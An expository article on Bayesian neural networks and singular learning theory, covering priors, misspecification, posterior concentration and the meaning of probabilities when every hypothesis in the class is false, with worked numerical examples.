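# Choosing the hypothesis class in Bayesian analysis of neural networks: exact and approximate correctness

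## Priors and posteriors over neural networks

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, instead of one fixed setting. David MacKay and Radford Neal developed the approach in the 1990s. The analyst starts with a prior distribution over the weights and uses Bayes' rule to update it on observed data, which gives a posterior distribution. Some researchers do this to get predictions with sensible error bars, while others use it as a theory of why trained networks predict well on data they weren't trained on. Both uses treat the candidate networks as competing explanations of how the data arose, as if one of them were exactly right.

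### Networks and log-loss

A network takes an input x, such as the pixels of an image, and passes it through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights, adds constants, and applies a fixed nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The last layer outputs a probability p(y | x, w) for each possible answer y, such as 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", where w is the list of all the network's weights.

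Log-loss scores these probabilities. It equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the answer that occurred, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.105 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.303. These losses are in nats because they use natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give the loss in bits, and one nat is about 1.443 bits. The training loss L(w) is the average log-loss over the n examples in the training data D.

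If the examples are independent, the likelihood p(D | w) is the product of the probabilities of all n observed answers. This equals exp(−n L(w)), where L(w) is the training loss, so a lower loss means a higher likelihood. The same relation holds for numerical predictions. If the network outputs the mean of a Gaussian distribution, the negative log-likelihood is the sum of squared errors, up to a scale factor and an additive constant, as *On weight and variance uncertainty in neural networks for regression tasks* (2025) sets out.

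### Bayes' rule for weights

The prior p(w) describes which weights are plausible before any data arrive. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for each weight. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) calls this the default and adds that no theory shows it to be better than the alternatives. The prior's parameters often come from ordinary training, where the starting weights are drawn at random from a Gaussian or uniform distribution that can also serve as a prior. For a ReLU layer fed by H units, a common variance is 2/H, because each unit sums H terms and, without dividing by H, its output would grow with H.

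The priors used in practice differ a good deal. The benchmark in *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses a zero-mean Gaussian prior with standard deviation 0.5 for the small images of the CIFAR-10 dataset. For the larger ImageNet dataset, it uses an informative prior centred on the weights of a trained network, with standard deviation 0.05.

Bayes' rule combines the prior with the likelihood:

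p(w | D) = p(w) × p(D | w) / p(D)

Weights that gave the observed answers high probability gain, and the rest lose. (Some analysts first raise the likelihood to a power, which Zhang and Randrianarisoa (2026), in *The Impact of Likelihood Tempering on the Limiting Predictive Moments*, call tempering.) The denominator p(D) is the evidence, the average of the likelihood over the prior:

p(D) = ∫ p(D | w) p(w) dw

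*Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) describes the marginal likelihood as the probability of generating the dataset by drawing weights at random from the prior. Its negative logarithm is the free energy. The marginal likelihood is an integral over weights because weights are continuous. Under a Gaussian or uniform prior, any single weight vector has a density but zero probability, so only regions of weight space have prior mass. Under a uniform prior, a region's mass is its share of the volume.

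The posterior predictive distribution for a new input is the average of the predictions of all weight settings, each counted in proportion to its posterior probability. Wilson and Izmailov hold that this averaging, more than the prior, distinguishes the Bayesian approach. Ordinary training keeps one weight setting, even though many settings usually fit the data about equally well and make different predictions on new inputs. Practitioners cannot compute the average exactly for a large network, so they approximate it. The *probly* benchmark, for example, averages the predictions of 100 weight samples drawn from a simplified posterior.

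### From weights to functions

A very small network shows what the prior is spread over. It has one input x and two hidden units with weights u₁ and u₂, each of which is either 0 or ln 3 (about 1.1). The network adds up the outputs of the two units,

s = ReLU(u₁x) + ReLU(u₂x),

and assigns the label 1 a probability of eˢ/(1 + eˢ). There are four weight vectors: (0, 0), (0, ln 3), (ln 3, 0) and (ln 3, ln 3). At x = 1 they give the label 1 probabilities of 1/2, 3/4, 3/4 and 9/10.

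The weight vectors (0, ln 3) and (ln 3, 0) give the same output for every input, since swapping the two units does not change their sum. The four weight vectors therefore yield three functions, which we call A, B and C in order of the probability they give to the label 1. A uniform prior over the weight vectors gives a non-uniform prior over the functions, with probability 1/4 on A, 1/2 on B and 1/4 on C.

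Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, define the parameter-function map, which sends each weight vector to the function it computes. In real networks, an enormous number of weight vectors compute the same function. According to *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), a network with hidden layers of widths n₁ to n_L has at least n₁! × … × n_L! relabellings of its units that leave its function unchanged, or about 7 × 10⁹⁵ for two layers of 40 units. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, catalogue other redundancies. With ReLU units, for instance, one can multiply a unit's incoming weights by any positive number and divide its outgoing weights by the same number, which gives a whole curve of weight vectors that compute the same function.

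In a large network with continuous weights, almost every weight vector has the same number of relabelled copies, so this factor cancels and relabelling alone does not make the prior uneven. The unevenness comes from redundancy that some functions have and others lack. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives a simple case in which all of a unit's outgoing weights are zero, so its incoming weights can take any values without affecting the output. Functions that the network can compute with units idle in this way tend to take up more of weight space.

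Valle Pérez and colleagues measured how unevenly a prior over weights distributes probability over functions, using a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one yes-or-no output. There are 128 possible inputs, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible functions, nearly all of which the network can express. They drew up to 10¹⁰ random weight settings and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared many times, whereas if all functions had been equally likely, almost certainly none would have appeared twice. The curve they fitted to the counts implies that prior probabilities range over 39 orders of magnitude, though most of that range is extrapolated, since counts from 10¹⁰ draws can span at most ten. Gaussian and uniform priors on the weights gave very similar results. *Neural Redshift* (2024) calls the uniform initialisation distribution an "uninformed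 prior", which is accurate for the weights but not for the functions, because the same paper shows that random networks favour functions of a particular complexity, which depends on the architecture.

People use the words "model" and "hypothesis" for at least four different things. One is a weight vector, such as (0, ln 3). Another is the function it computes, in this case B. A third is the hypothesis class {A, B, C}, the set of all candidate distributions that the architecture can express. The fourth is the proposition that one of A, B and C is exactly the process that produces the labels, which, unlike the set, can be true or false. The prior probabilities of A, B and C sum to one, so the proposition has probability one within the calculation from the start and no data can lower it, even though hardly anyone would give it more than a tiny probability for real networks. In describing Bayesian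 model selection, Arbel and colleagues explicitly suppose that the data come from one of the candidate models and that the only uncertainty is which one.

### One update, worked through

Suppose we observe four data points, all with input x = 1 and with labels 1, 1, 1 and 0. The likelihood of these labels is (1/2)⁴ under A, (3/4)³ × 1/4 under B, and (9/10)³ × 1/10 under C.

| Function | Probability of label 1 | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
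|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.0156 | 0.18 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.1055 | 0.0527 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.0729 | 0.0182 | 0.21 |

The fifth column sums to 0.0866, which is the evidence. Dividing each entry by the evidence gives the posterior. The posterior predictive probability that the next label is 1 is 0.18 × 0.50 + 0.61 × 0.75 + 0.21 × 0.90, or about 0.736.

If the analyst had given the three functions equal prior probabilities, regardless of how many weight vectors produce each one, the posterior probability of B would have been 0.44 instead of 0.61. The prediction would have been 0.731, almost the same as before, so a different prior can change the probabilities of hypotheses a lot while barely changing predictions.

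### Exact fit and exact correctness

B has a training loss of 0.562 nats, the lowest that any network could have on these data. The input is always the same, so a network can assign only one probability to the label 1, and B assigns 3/4, which matches the observed frequency. B is therefore an exact fit, meaning a network with zero error, or the lowest possible loss, on the training data.

Whether B is exactly correct is a question about the process behind the data. Let that process produce the label 1 with probability 0.8. The expected loss of a network is its average log-loss on fresh data from the process, as opposed to its training loss on the four points in hand. It comes to 0.693 nats for A, 0.507 for B and 0.545 for C. Someone who knew the true probability and used it would still lose 0.500 nats per label, because the labels are random. The excess over this floor is the Kullback–Leibler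 (KL) divergence, the expected extra log-loss from predicting with a distribution p when a distribution q generates the data:

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(y) ln [q(y) / p(y)]

The sum runs over the possible answers y, and when inputs vary, one also averages over the inputs. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only if p and q agree. It is not symmetric, so exchanging p and q generally changes its value. Here it is 0.193 nats for A, 0.007 for B and 0.044 for C. B is therefore the best-in-class network, meaning the member of the class with the smallest expected loss. B is also an exact fit, but no member of the class is exactly correct, which statisticians call misspecification.

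In classification, researchers often ignore the output probabilities and look only at the labels a network chooses, so exact fit means no training errors. *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach with the same kind of seven-input problem. The likelihood of a function is 1 if it gets every training label right and 0 otherwise, so the evidence is the probability that a network with random weights fits the whole training set. If the training set holds 64 of the 128 inputs, then 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit it exactly, but only one of them also labels the other 64 inputs correctly. Exact fit is easy for large networks, which, as Levine points out, can reach zero training error even on labels that are pure noise.

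Valle Pérez and colleagues call a problem "realizable" when a network can reach zero training error, whereas statisticians usually reserve the word for a class that contains the true distribution. Levine makes this second, far stronger assumption when setting out the theory of prior volume. It can fail even when a network's mean is right for every input. For example, if the network's outputs always carry Gaussian noise of a fixed width but the process it models has no noise, its distribution will still be wrong.

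Calculating the posterior on more data does not reveal the problem. In the worked example, each further data point raises the log odds of B against C by 0.037 nats on average. After 1,000 points the expected gain is 37 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 10¹⁶ to one, and the odds of B against A grow even faster. The posterior probability of B approaches 1 even though B is false. Wilson and Izmailov describe the same behaviour for models that are too simple to contain the truth, where the posterior contracts around an erroneous solution.

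A number so close to 1 is hard to interpret as the probability that B is exactly correct, at least for someone who knows how the labels were made, yet people usually interpret Bayesian probabilities this way. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (2022) treats this mismatch as a general problem for Bayesians, because scientists often study hypotheses that they know to be false. For neural networks, the problem raises the questions of what the probability in such an analysis is a probability of, and whether the answer changes the results or only how people describe them.

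## Why the claim that some network is exactly correct has almost no probability

Singular learning theory is a branch of Bayesian statistics that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models, such as neural networks, in which many weight vectors can give the same distribution. Its central results describe the free energy. In a 2024 online discussion of the theory, the AI safety researcher Lucius Bushnaq objected that the usual derivations of these results assume that one of the candidate networks is exactly correct, which he said no one should believe.

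### The argument

Let M be the proposition that some network in the hypothesis class is exactly correct. Bushnaq first went over the standard reason why Bayesian model selection penalises models with many parameters. Suppose an analyst gives M a prior probability of 0.8 and divides it evenly among N hypotheses, so that each gets 0.8/N, or roughly 1/N. The data then rule out all but one of them. The probability of the data given M is an average over the N hypotheses, so it equals the survivor's likelihood divided by N. Bayes' rule gives

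p(M | D) = 0.8 × p(D | M) / [0.8 × p(D | M) + 0.2 × p(D | not M)]

If N is a million and the survivor predicted the data with certainty, p(D | M) is 10⁻⁶. If the possibilities outside the class give the data a probability of 0.001, the posterior probability of M falls to 0.004. If they give the data a probability of only 10⁻⁹, the posterior probability of M rises above 0.999. A large N therefore lowers the posterior probability of M only when the possibilities outside the class give the data a higher probability than the class does on average.

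A network with k weights of 32 bits each has 2^(32k) possible settings, so dividing the probability evenly gives each setting almost none. Bushnaq attributed the low probability to the prior. Probabilities must sum to one across an unlimited number of hypotheses, so a sensible analyst gives more to the simple ones. In singular learning theory, the penalty for complexity is smaller because many weight vectors express the same hypothesis and their probabilities add up, as those of (0, ln 3) and (ln 3, 0) did for function B.

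*Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) makes the same correction to the Bayesian information criterion. For a model with d weights and n data points, the criterion adds a penalty of (d/2) ln n to the training loss summed over the data. With 1,000 weights and 10,000 data points, the penalty is about 4,600 nats. The formula holds only for regular models, in which different weights always give different distributions and the loss curves upward in every direction around the best weights. Neural networks are singular, meaning they break these conditions, and their penalty is λ ln n, where λ is the learning coefficient. If λ were 50 in this example, the penalty would be about 460 nats.

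All of this concerns how p(M) divides among the networks. Bushnaq's main objection concerns p(M) itself:

1. The standard derivation treats p(M) as the probability that one of the weight settings predicts the data exactly.
2. A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, might have 150 billion weights of 16 bits each. That allows 2 to the power 2.4 trillion settings. Nobody expects any of them to predict every text it could ever meet, with no error beyond what physics makes unavoidable.
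3. So p(M) is close to zero before any data arrive.
4. The probability that a particular network is exactly correct is a share of p(M), so it is close to zero too, and nearly all the probability belongs outside the class.

Bushnaq suggested starting from a class that an analyst could believe in beforehand, such as the claim that one of these networks might get an average loss below 1.1 on held-out data, meaning data kept back from training. (A claim of that kind does not yet assign probabilities to data, which is one of the difficulties with defining a class by its loss.)

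The second premise is stronger than exact correctness requires. If the next word of a text is partly random, a network can give every word its true probability and still have a positive loss. But M still has almost no probability, because an exactly correct network would have to give exactly the right probability to every possible next word in every context.

### Zero volume, small volume and a false class

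The probability p(M) is only one of several quantities in this subject that are zero or close to it. A classifier with one adjustable weight, a threshold t, shows how they differ. It takes an input x between 0 and 1 and assigns the label 1 if x is at least t, and 0 otherwise. The prior on t is uniform between 0 and 1. The two training examples are x = 0.30 with label 0 and x = 0.31 with label 1.

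Every threshold above 0.30 and up to 0.31 labels both examples correctly, so the exact fits have a prior mass of 0.01. More examples would narrow the gap and shrink this mass, but it stays positive for any finite data set that some range of thresholds can fit. The evidence that Mingard and colleagues use is also a prior mass of exact fits, since it is the probability that a random network fits the whole training set.

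Suppose the labels come from a threshold of 0.305. Then M is true, and an analyst could even be certain of it. But under the continuous prior, the probability that t is exactly 0.305 is zero, and it remains zero after any amount of data. In a network, the exactly correct weights may form a curve or surface instead of a point, but a surface with fewer dimensions than weight space also has zero volume. The zero probability is not a problem, because the posterior can still concentrate in an ever narrower interval around 0.305.

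Suppose instead that the real rule also labels inputs above 0.9 as 0. No threshold reproduces that rule, so M is false, and an analyst who suspects such exceptions should give M a low probability. But the thresholds that fit the two training examples still have a prior mass of 0.01, so measuring volume in weight space provides no evidence about p(M).

Exact fits have positive mass only because the classifier is judged by its labels alone. If a network instead outputs a probability that varies continuously with its weights, it fits the labels 1, 1, 1 and 0 exactly only when its output is 3/4. The weights that produce this output typically have zero mass, and only a tolerance set around them has positive mass.

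### What p(M) changes

Bushnaq's conclusion concerns absolute probabilities, whereas an ordinary Bayesian analysis of a network calculates conditional ones. The two are related by

p(w | D) = p(w | D, M) × p(M | D)

where w stands for the proposition that the network with weights w is exactly correct. The first factor on the right is the usual posterior. The second is the same for every network in the class, so it cancels from the odds between any two of them.

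In the worked example, B and C had conditional posterior probabilities of 0.61 and 0.21, and the evidence p(D | M) was 0.0866. Converting the conditional probabilities to absolute ones requires p(D | not M), the probability of the data if none of A, B and C is correct. One analyst might suppose that the label 1 has some other fixed chance, with every value from 0 to 1 equally plausible, which makes p(D | not M) equal to 0.05. Another might suppose that the labels follow a strict cycle of 1, 1, 1, 0, which makes it 1.

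| Prior p(M) | Likelihood if M is false | Posterior probability of M | Odds of B against C | Probability that B is exactly correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 2.9 | 0.53 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.26 | 2.9 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.0017 | 2.9 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.00009 | 2.9 | 0.00005 |

The probability that B is exactly correct varies by a factor of about 10,000, but the odds of B against C stay the same. The free energy also does not depend on p(M), because it is minus the logarithm of p(D | M). An analyst can therefore compare the evidence for two architectures without deciding how likely it is that either contains the truth.

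Nobody can compute the absolute probabilities for real networks, partly because p(M) is low and partly because the hypothesis "none of these networks" does not assign a probability to any data set. To get one, an analyst would need a prior over every process that the architecture cannot express and the likelihood under each, which nobody has.

Predictions depend more than odds do on what an analyst assumes if M is false. Given M, the probability that the next label is 1 is 0.736. If M is false, the analyst with a uniform prior over chances gets 0.667, and the analyst who believes in the cycle gets 1. If p(M) is 0.001, each analyst's overall prediction nearly equals the one they make assuming M is false. So someone who accepts Bushnaq's argument and still uses the networks' averaged prediction needs a separate reason to think that false networks predict well.

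### Where the posterior goes when every network is wrong

Statisticians have offered such a reason since the 1960s. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that, under certain conditions, the posterior concentrates on a particular set of parameter values, the "asymptotic carrier", as data accumulate. If the model is correct, this set contains only the true value. If the model is wrong, the set can contain several values, and the posterior need not settle into a fixed distribution over them.

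*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved that the posterior concentrates near the best-in-class member, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. The cause is the kind of steady gain in log odds that B made on C, which was 0.037 nats per data point. Any distribution with a higher expected loss than the best one falls behind at a constant average rate, so its odds shrink exponentially.

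One of the theorem's two main conditions is a minimum prior mass near the best member. For a tolerance ε² that shrinks as n grows, the distributions whose expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε² must have a prior mass of at least exp(−Lnε²), for some constant L. (The squared difference in log-probability must also average at most ε² over this set.) With L = 1, n = 1,000 and ε² = 0.05, the required mass is only e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻²². A tiny prior mass near the best network therefore does not prevent concentration, provided that it does not shrink too fast as n grows.

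The other condition limits the complexity of the class, because prior mass near the best member is not enough. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives counterexamples in which every tolerance set around the best member has positive prior mass, yet the posterior fails to concentrate there. This can happen because the posterior mass of a region depends on the average likelihood over the whole region, and many distributions that predict badly individually can predict well as a mixture. The paper also proves that a region loses all its posterior mass if it is convex, meaning that it contains all mixtures of its members, and every member is worse than the best member of the class by a fixed margin. Kleijn and van der Vaart therefore count how many convex pieces it takes to cover the distributions far from the best one.

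Neural network classes are generally not convex, since the average of two networks' output probabilities is usually not the output of any single network of the same size. As data accumulate, the posterior concentrates on the best single member of the class, even when a mixture would predict better. In the class {A, B, C}, for example, a mixture of two parts B and one part C gives the label 1 its true probability of 0.8, but the posterior concentrates on B, so the prediction goes to 0.75.

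Even when M is false, the best member sometimes gets the important part of the distribution right, such as its mean. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that, under suitable conditions, a Bayesian regression that assumes Gaussian noise still converges to the true regression function when the real noise is not Gaussian.

None of these results requires anyone to believe M. They describe what the posterior does when data come from some outside process, with p(M) = 1 set by convention. Kleijn and van der Vaart also allow priors that put some mass outside the class, and the posterior then moves inside it if that mass is small enough. Bushnaq's analyst instead puts nearly all the prior mass outside the class. Watanabe (2010), in *Asymptotic learning curve and renormalizable condition in statistical learning theory*, remarks that the "prior" need not represent prior knowledge, which removes the false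 belief but leaves open what the resulting probabilities mean.

### Relatively finite variance

Singular learning theory gives a more detailed account of the free energy. Let w₀ be a best-in-class weight vector with training loss L(w₀). Under Watanabe's conditions,

free energy = n L(w₀) + λ ln n − (m − 1) ln ln n + a remainder that stays bounded

where m is a whole number, called the multiplicity, that depends on the shape of the loss near the best weights. Murfet and colleagues call it critical to the standard results that the class contains the true distribution. Without that assumption, the theory needs a further condition, relatively finite variance.

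For an observation x, let r(x, w) be the log-probability that w₀ gives to x minus the log-probability that w gives to it, in other words the lead of w₀ over w on that observation. Its average over the true distribution, K(w), is the excess expected loss of w. The condition requires a constant c such that, for every w,

average of r(x, w)² ≤ c × K(w)

After n observations, the lead of w₀ over w is nK(w) on average, with random fluctuations of at most about √(cnK(w)) if the condition holds. The lead therefore exceeds the fluctuations once nK(w) is well above c, and only weights whose excess loss is around 1/n or less still fit the data about as well as w₀. The prior mass of these weights shrinks roughly as (1/n)^λ, and its negative logarithm gives the λ ln n term in the formula. *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics* (2024) explains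 that if the condition fails, the average no longer bounds the variance and the free energy behaves differently.

Under this condition, all optimal weights give the same probabilities to data that actually occur, as Nagayasu and Watanabe (2020) prove in *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique*. If w is as good as w₀, then K(w) = 0, so by the condition the average of r² is also zero. Since r² is never negative, r must be zero on all data that actually occur, which means w gives those data the same probabilities as w₀.

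A class satisfies the condition automatically if it is regular or contains the truth. According to *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012), a class that is both singular and misspecified does not satisfy it in general, and real neural networks are presumably both. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023) notes that the condition holds by construction in experiments where another network of the same kind generates the labels, but says it is "unclear how reasonable" the assumption is for real data.

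Nagayasu and Watanabe give an example with one neuron. The true mean rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from −2 to −1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls back to 0 at x = 2. The neuron outputs σ(ax + b), where σ is S-shaped, so the output can rise or fall with x but cannot do both. The settings (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) and (−5.13, 7.71) are equally good. The first follows the rise and misses the fall, and the second does the reverse. At x = 2, where the true mean is 0, the first outputs about 1 and the second about 0.07. The average free energy then gains a term, −μ√n with μ positive, which outgrows the λ ln n term.

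The √n comes from chance variation in the data. Kleijn and van der Vaart describe a simpler tie, in which the true distribution is a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1, but the class allows only means of at least 1 or at most −1. The means 1 and −1 are equally good. Each observation x changes the log odds between them by 2x, so after 100 observations the log odds are typically about 20 nats away from zero, or odds of several hundred million to one in favour of one of two equally wrong answers. More data can reverse which mean is favoured, which fits Berk's finding that the posterior need not settle.

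Exact ties may be rare, and Kleijn and van der Vaart call their own example somewhat artificial, but near-ties have much the same effect until the data set is large. Suppose two networks differ by 0.001 nats in expected loss, and the difference between their losses on a single example has a standard deviation of 1 nat. After n examples, the better network's total lead has an expected value of 0.001n nats and a standard deviation of about √n nats, so the expected lead reaches one standard deviation only at around a million examples.

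Agreement among the optimal weights does not guarantee the condition either. In a counterexample from Watanabe, the truth is a two-dimensional Gaussian centred on the origin, and the class consists of Gaussians centred on the points (a, √(a⁴ − a² + 1)). The best member is at a = 0. Near that point, the curve of centres is almost a circle around the origin, so moving along it changes the distribution much more than the expected loss. The excess loss is a⁴/2, while the average of r² is about a². The average of r² is therefore about 200 times the excess loss at a = 0.1 and 20,000 times at a = 0.01, and the ratio grows without bound as a approaches 0, so no constant c is large enough. The expected loss of a Gaussian drawn from the posterior then approaches the minimum at a rate of n^(−2/3) instead of the usual 1/n.

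### Inputs that never occur in the data

Even when the condition holds, optimal weights are guaranteed to agree only on inputs that the true distribution produces. For example, if the earlier small network with two ReLU units can also have negative weights, then (ln 3, 0) and (ln 3, −ln 3) make identical predictions for every positive input, because the second unit outputs zero in both cases. At x = −1, however, the first network gives the label 1 a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it 3/4. If all the data have positive inputs, the posterior odds between the two networks always equal the prior odds.

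Kleijn and van der Vaart treat this case separately from genuine ties. They point out that when distributions differ only on outcomes that never occur, the observations cannot distinguish them, so the posterior cannot either. Their theorem still holds because it uses a distance that ignores such differences. But the difference matters to a user who later gives the network a negative input.

Bushnaq had raised a related complaint, that singular learning theory assumes all the weight settings left in the posterior after training belong to one hypothesis, although some may behave quite differently outside the training data. Bushnaq guessed that one could separate them by comparing their hidden representations, the numbers that a network's inner layers compute, over the training data. In this pair, the second unit outputs zero on all positive inputs in both networks, so the comparison would have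 to use its value before the ReLU, which is zero in one network and negative in the other.

### The rejoinder and the change of mind

A proponent of singular learning theory replied to Bushnaq that statisticians already have a name, unrealizability, for a truth outside the class, and that Watanabe's later textbook deals with it. The proponent even considers it central to the theory, because it allows the posterior to jump from one region of weight space to another as data accumulate. The free energy formula shows that this can happen even if neither region contains an exactly correct network. Suppose one region has a loss higher by 0.01 nats per example but a learning coefficient lower by 20. That region has the lower free energy until 0.01n exceeds 20 ln n, at about n = 20,000 examples, and after that the posterior favours the more accurate region.

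Bushnaq replied that this was a different problem. The complaint was that the prior and the free energy refer to a proposition so implausible that its posterior probability is negligible compared with that of the hypotheses the class leaves out. Bushnaq was not objecting that the theory misdescribes the posterior when the truth lies outside the class. After looking at the textbook, Bushnaq added that Watanabe's arguments there instead concern the KL divergence between the true distribution and the posterior's averaged prediction. Bushnaq wanted to translate them into Bayesian terms before judging them.

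Both of them have a point. The concentration theorems do not supply a value for p(M | D), and a posterior probability of 0.99 for a network is not a reason to be 99% sure that it is exactly correct. But the theorems do not imply that it is, so a p(M) near zero does not refute them. Their limitation is that they do not establish how far the best network is from the truth. In the example, B is only 0.007 nats away, but the posterior would concentrate on the best member just as firmly if every network in the class were a very poor approximation.

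The proponent originally wrote that the prior hardly matters because, subject to some technical conditions, the learning coefficient is the same for any prior that is positive at the best weights. Bushnaq objected that these conditions are not weak. If each weight vector were a separate hypothesis, a prior that satisfied them would spread probability far too thinly. The proponent later changed their view, partly under Bushnaq's influence, and added a note to say so. According to the note, the essential point is that a uniform prior over codes amounts to a Solomonoff prior, which gives a program of length k bits a weight of 2⁻ᵏ.

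A uniform choice among strings of a fixed length favours short programs, even with no built-in preference for simplicity, because short programs leave more room for padding. Among all 20-bit strings, a 5-bit program followed by 15 unused bits accounts for 2¹⁵ strings, or one in 32, while a 15-bit program accounts for only one in 32,768. Idle units in a neural network similarly favour functions that do not need them.

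How far the analogy applies to weights depends on the architecture. *The Local Learning Coefficient* describes a model with one weight w between 0 and 1 whose output is w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, where f₁ is a simple function and f₂ is a random lookup table. The learning coefficient is 1/2 for the simple function and 1/16 for the table. If the mean squared difference between the two functions is 1, weights that match the table to within a mean squared error of one millionth fill 42% of the interval, compared with about 0.01% for the simple function. The paper calls the example contrived, since weights in real networks do more than blend two given functions, but it shows that a larger volume does not always mean a simpler function.

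Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, have since proved part of the connection. For any Bayesian model that meets certain computability conditions, they construct a single program that reads random bits and outputs data. The probability that it outputs a given data set matches the model's evidence to within a factor of about 5.2. This program is one of those that the Solomonoff distribution averages over. The Solomonoff code length of the data, which is the negative logarithm of their probability under that distribution, is therefore at most the free energy plus a constant that accounts for describing the model. This is only an upper bound, so it does not show that a uniform prior over weights is a Solomonoff prior. The bound holds for every data string, whether or not M is true. Troiani and Murfet need to assume relatively finite variance only when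 they replace the free energy with its expansion in terms of λ.

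## What a probability means when every hypothesis is known to be false

A network's posterior probability needs another meaning if it is not the probability that the network is exactly correct. Philosophers of science face the same difficulty with far simpler models. Olav Vassend calls this the interpretive problem and derives it from the axioms of probability in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*.

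### Why the axioms require zero

Vassend's main example is a formula for estimating a tropical storm's highest wind speed Y from its lowest air pressure X:

Y = α(1010 − X)ⁿ + ε

Here ε is random error, and researchers fit α and n to data. Each pair of values for α and n is a hypothesis about how wind speed depends on pressure. The formula relies on physically impossible idealisations, so the researchers know in advance that all these hypotheses are false. Linguists' family trees of languages are false in a similar way, because they assume that a language splits instantly and that its branches stay separate for ever.

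Let K be the researchers' background knowledge and θ any one of the hypotheses.

1. K entails that θ is false.
2. Whatever K entails has probability 1, so p(not θ) = 1.
3. Exactly one of θ and "not θ" is true, so p(θ) + p(not θ) = 1, and therefore p(θ) = 0.

The same steps give every hypothesis in the class probability zero. Whole intervals of values get probability zero, not only the single values that have zero probability under any continuous prior. Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so statisticians give the hypotheses positive probabilities anyway, since otherwise they would rule them all out before looking at any data. For neural networks, Bushnaq's argument makes p(M) tiny instead of zero, and the axioms limit the combined probability of all the networks to p(M).

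A false assumption in a model does not always cause this problem. *Bayesian Statistical Inference and Approximate Truth* (Vassend, 2016) contrasts the mass of an object with the slope of a fitted line. Someone who weighs an object may wrongly assume that the scale's errors are Gaussian, but the object still has a mass, so "the mass is 2 kg" can have an ordinary probability. But if the true relationship between two quantities is curved, it has no constant rate of change, so a slope of 2 has a meaning only inside the model. Network weights are like the slope, because a weight of 0.37 in the third layer does not measure anything outside the network.

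Some statisticians decline to interpret the probabilities as beliefs. Vassend discusses Gelman and Shalizi, who call the probabilities of parameters "regularization devices", meaning tools that keep estimates from following the data too closely. Morey, Romeijn and Rouder prefer odds because they hold that models are neither true nor false. Vassend replies that odds of 5 to 1 between two such models are just as hard to interpret. The odds of 2.9 for B against C also need an interpretation. Gelman and Shalizi's view is coherent for someone who only wants good predictions, although Vassend considers it an admission of defeat. On their view, the prior no longer expresses knowledge, so it is unclear how an analyst should use background knowledge to choose one.

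If p(θ) is instead the probability that θ is approximately true, meaning within some tolerance of the truth, the probabilities can sum to more than 1, because several hypotheses can be approximately true at once. For example, when the label 1 has a true probability of 0.8, B and C both have a KL divergence below 0.05 nats. With that tolerance, someone who knew the true probability would have to give B and C a probability of 1 each, for a total of 2. Vassend shows that this problem is general for continuous parameters, because if closeness to the truth varies continuously with the parameter, either no hypothesis or infinitely many fall within the tolerance. Listing every combination of hypotheses that might be approximately true would make the alternatives mutually exclusive again, but n hypotheses give 2ⁿ combinations, each of which would need a likelihood.

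### The closest hypothesis

Vassend's own proposal replaces the threshold with a comparison of how close hypotheses are to the truth. Philosophers since Karl Popper have studied this closeness, called verisimilitude, which allows one false statement to be better than another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is the claim that electrons, protons and neutrons are the fundamental components of atoms, which is false but may well be an improvement on a statement that is true whatever atoms are like.

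On the verisimilitude reading in *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference*, p(θ) is the probability that θ is the hypothesis in the class closest to the truth, according to some chosen measure of closeness. Vassend replaces "true" with "closest" in the axioms. The whole class then has probability 1 even if every member is false, because under mild mathematical conditions some member must be closest. If the class contains the truth and the measure ranks it above every other hypothesis, these probabilities equal the ordinary ones. Vassend's 2016 paper mentions KL divergence as a candidate measure. With that measure, the probability of B is the probability that B is the best-in-class network.

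Probabilities of being closest add up only for hypotheses that cannot tie. The weight vectors (0, ln 3) and (ln 3, 0) always tie because both compute B. If B is certainly the closest function, each of these weight vectors is certainly a closest one and should have probability 1, but the posterior gives each only half of B's probability. Reading a probability as the probability of being closest therefore has to apply to functions instead of weight vectors. Even then it fails if different functions tie, as Nagayasu and Watanabe's two neuron settings do.

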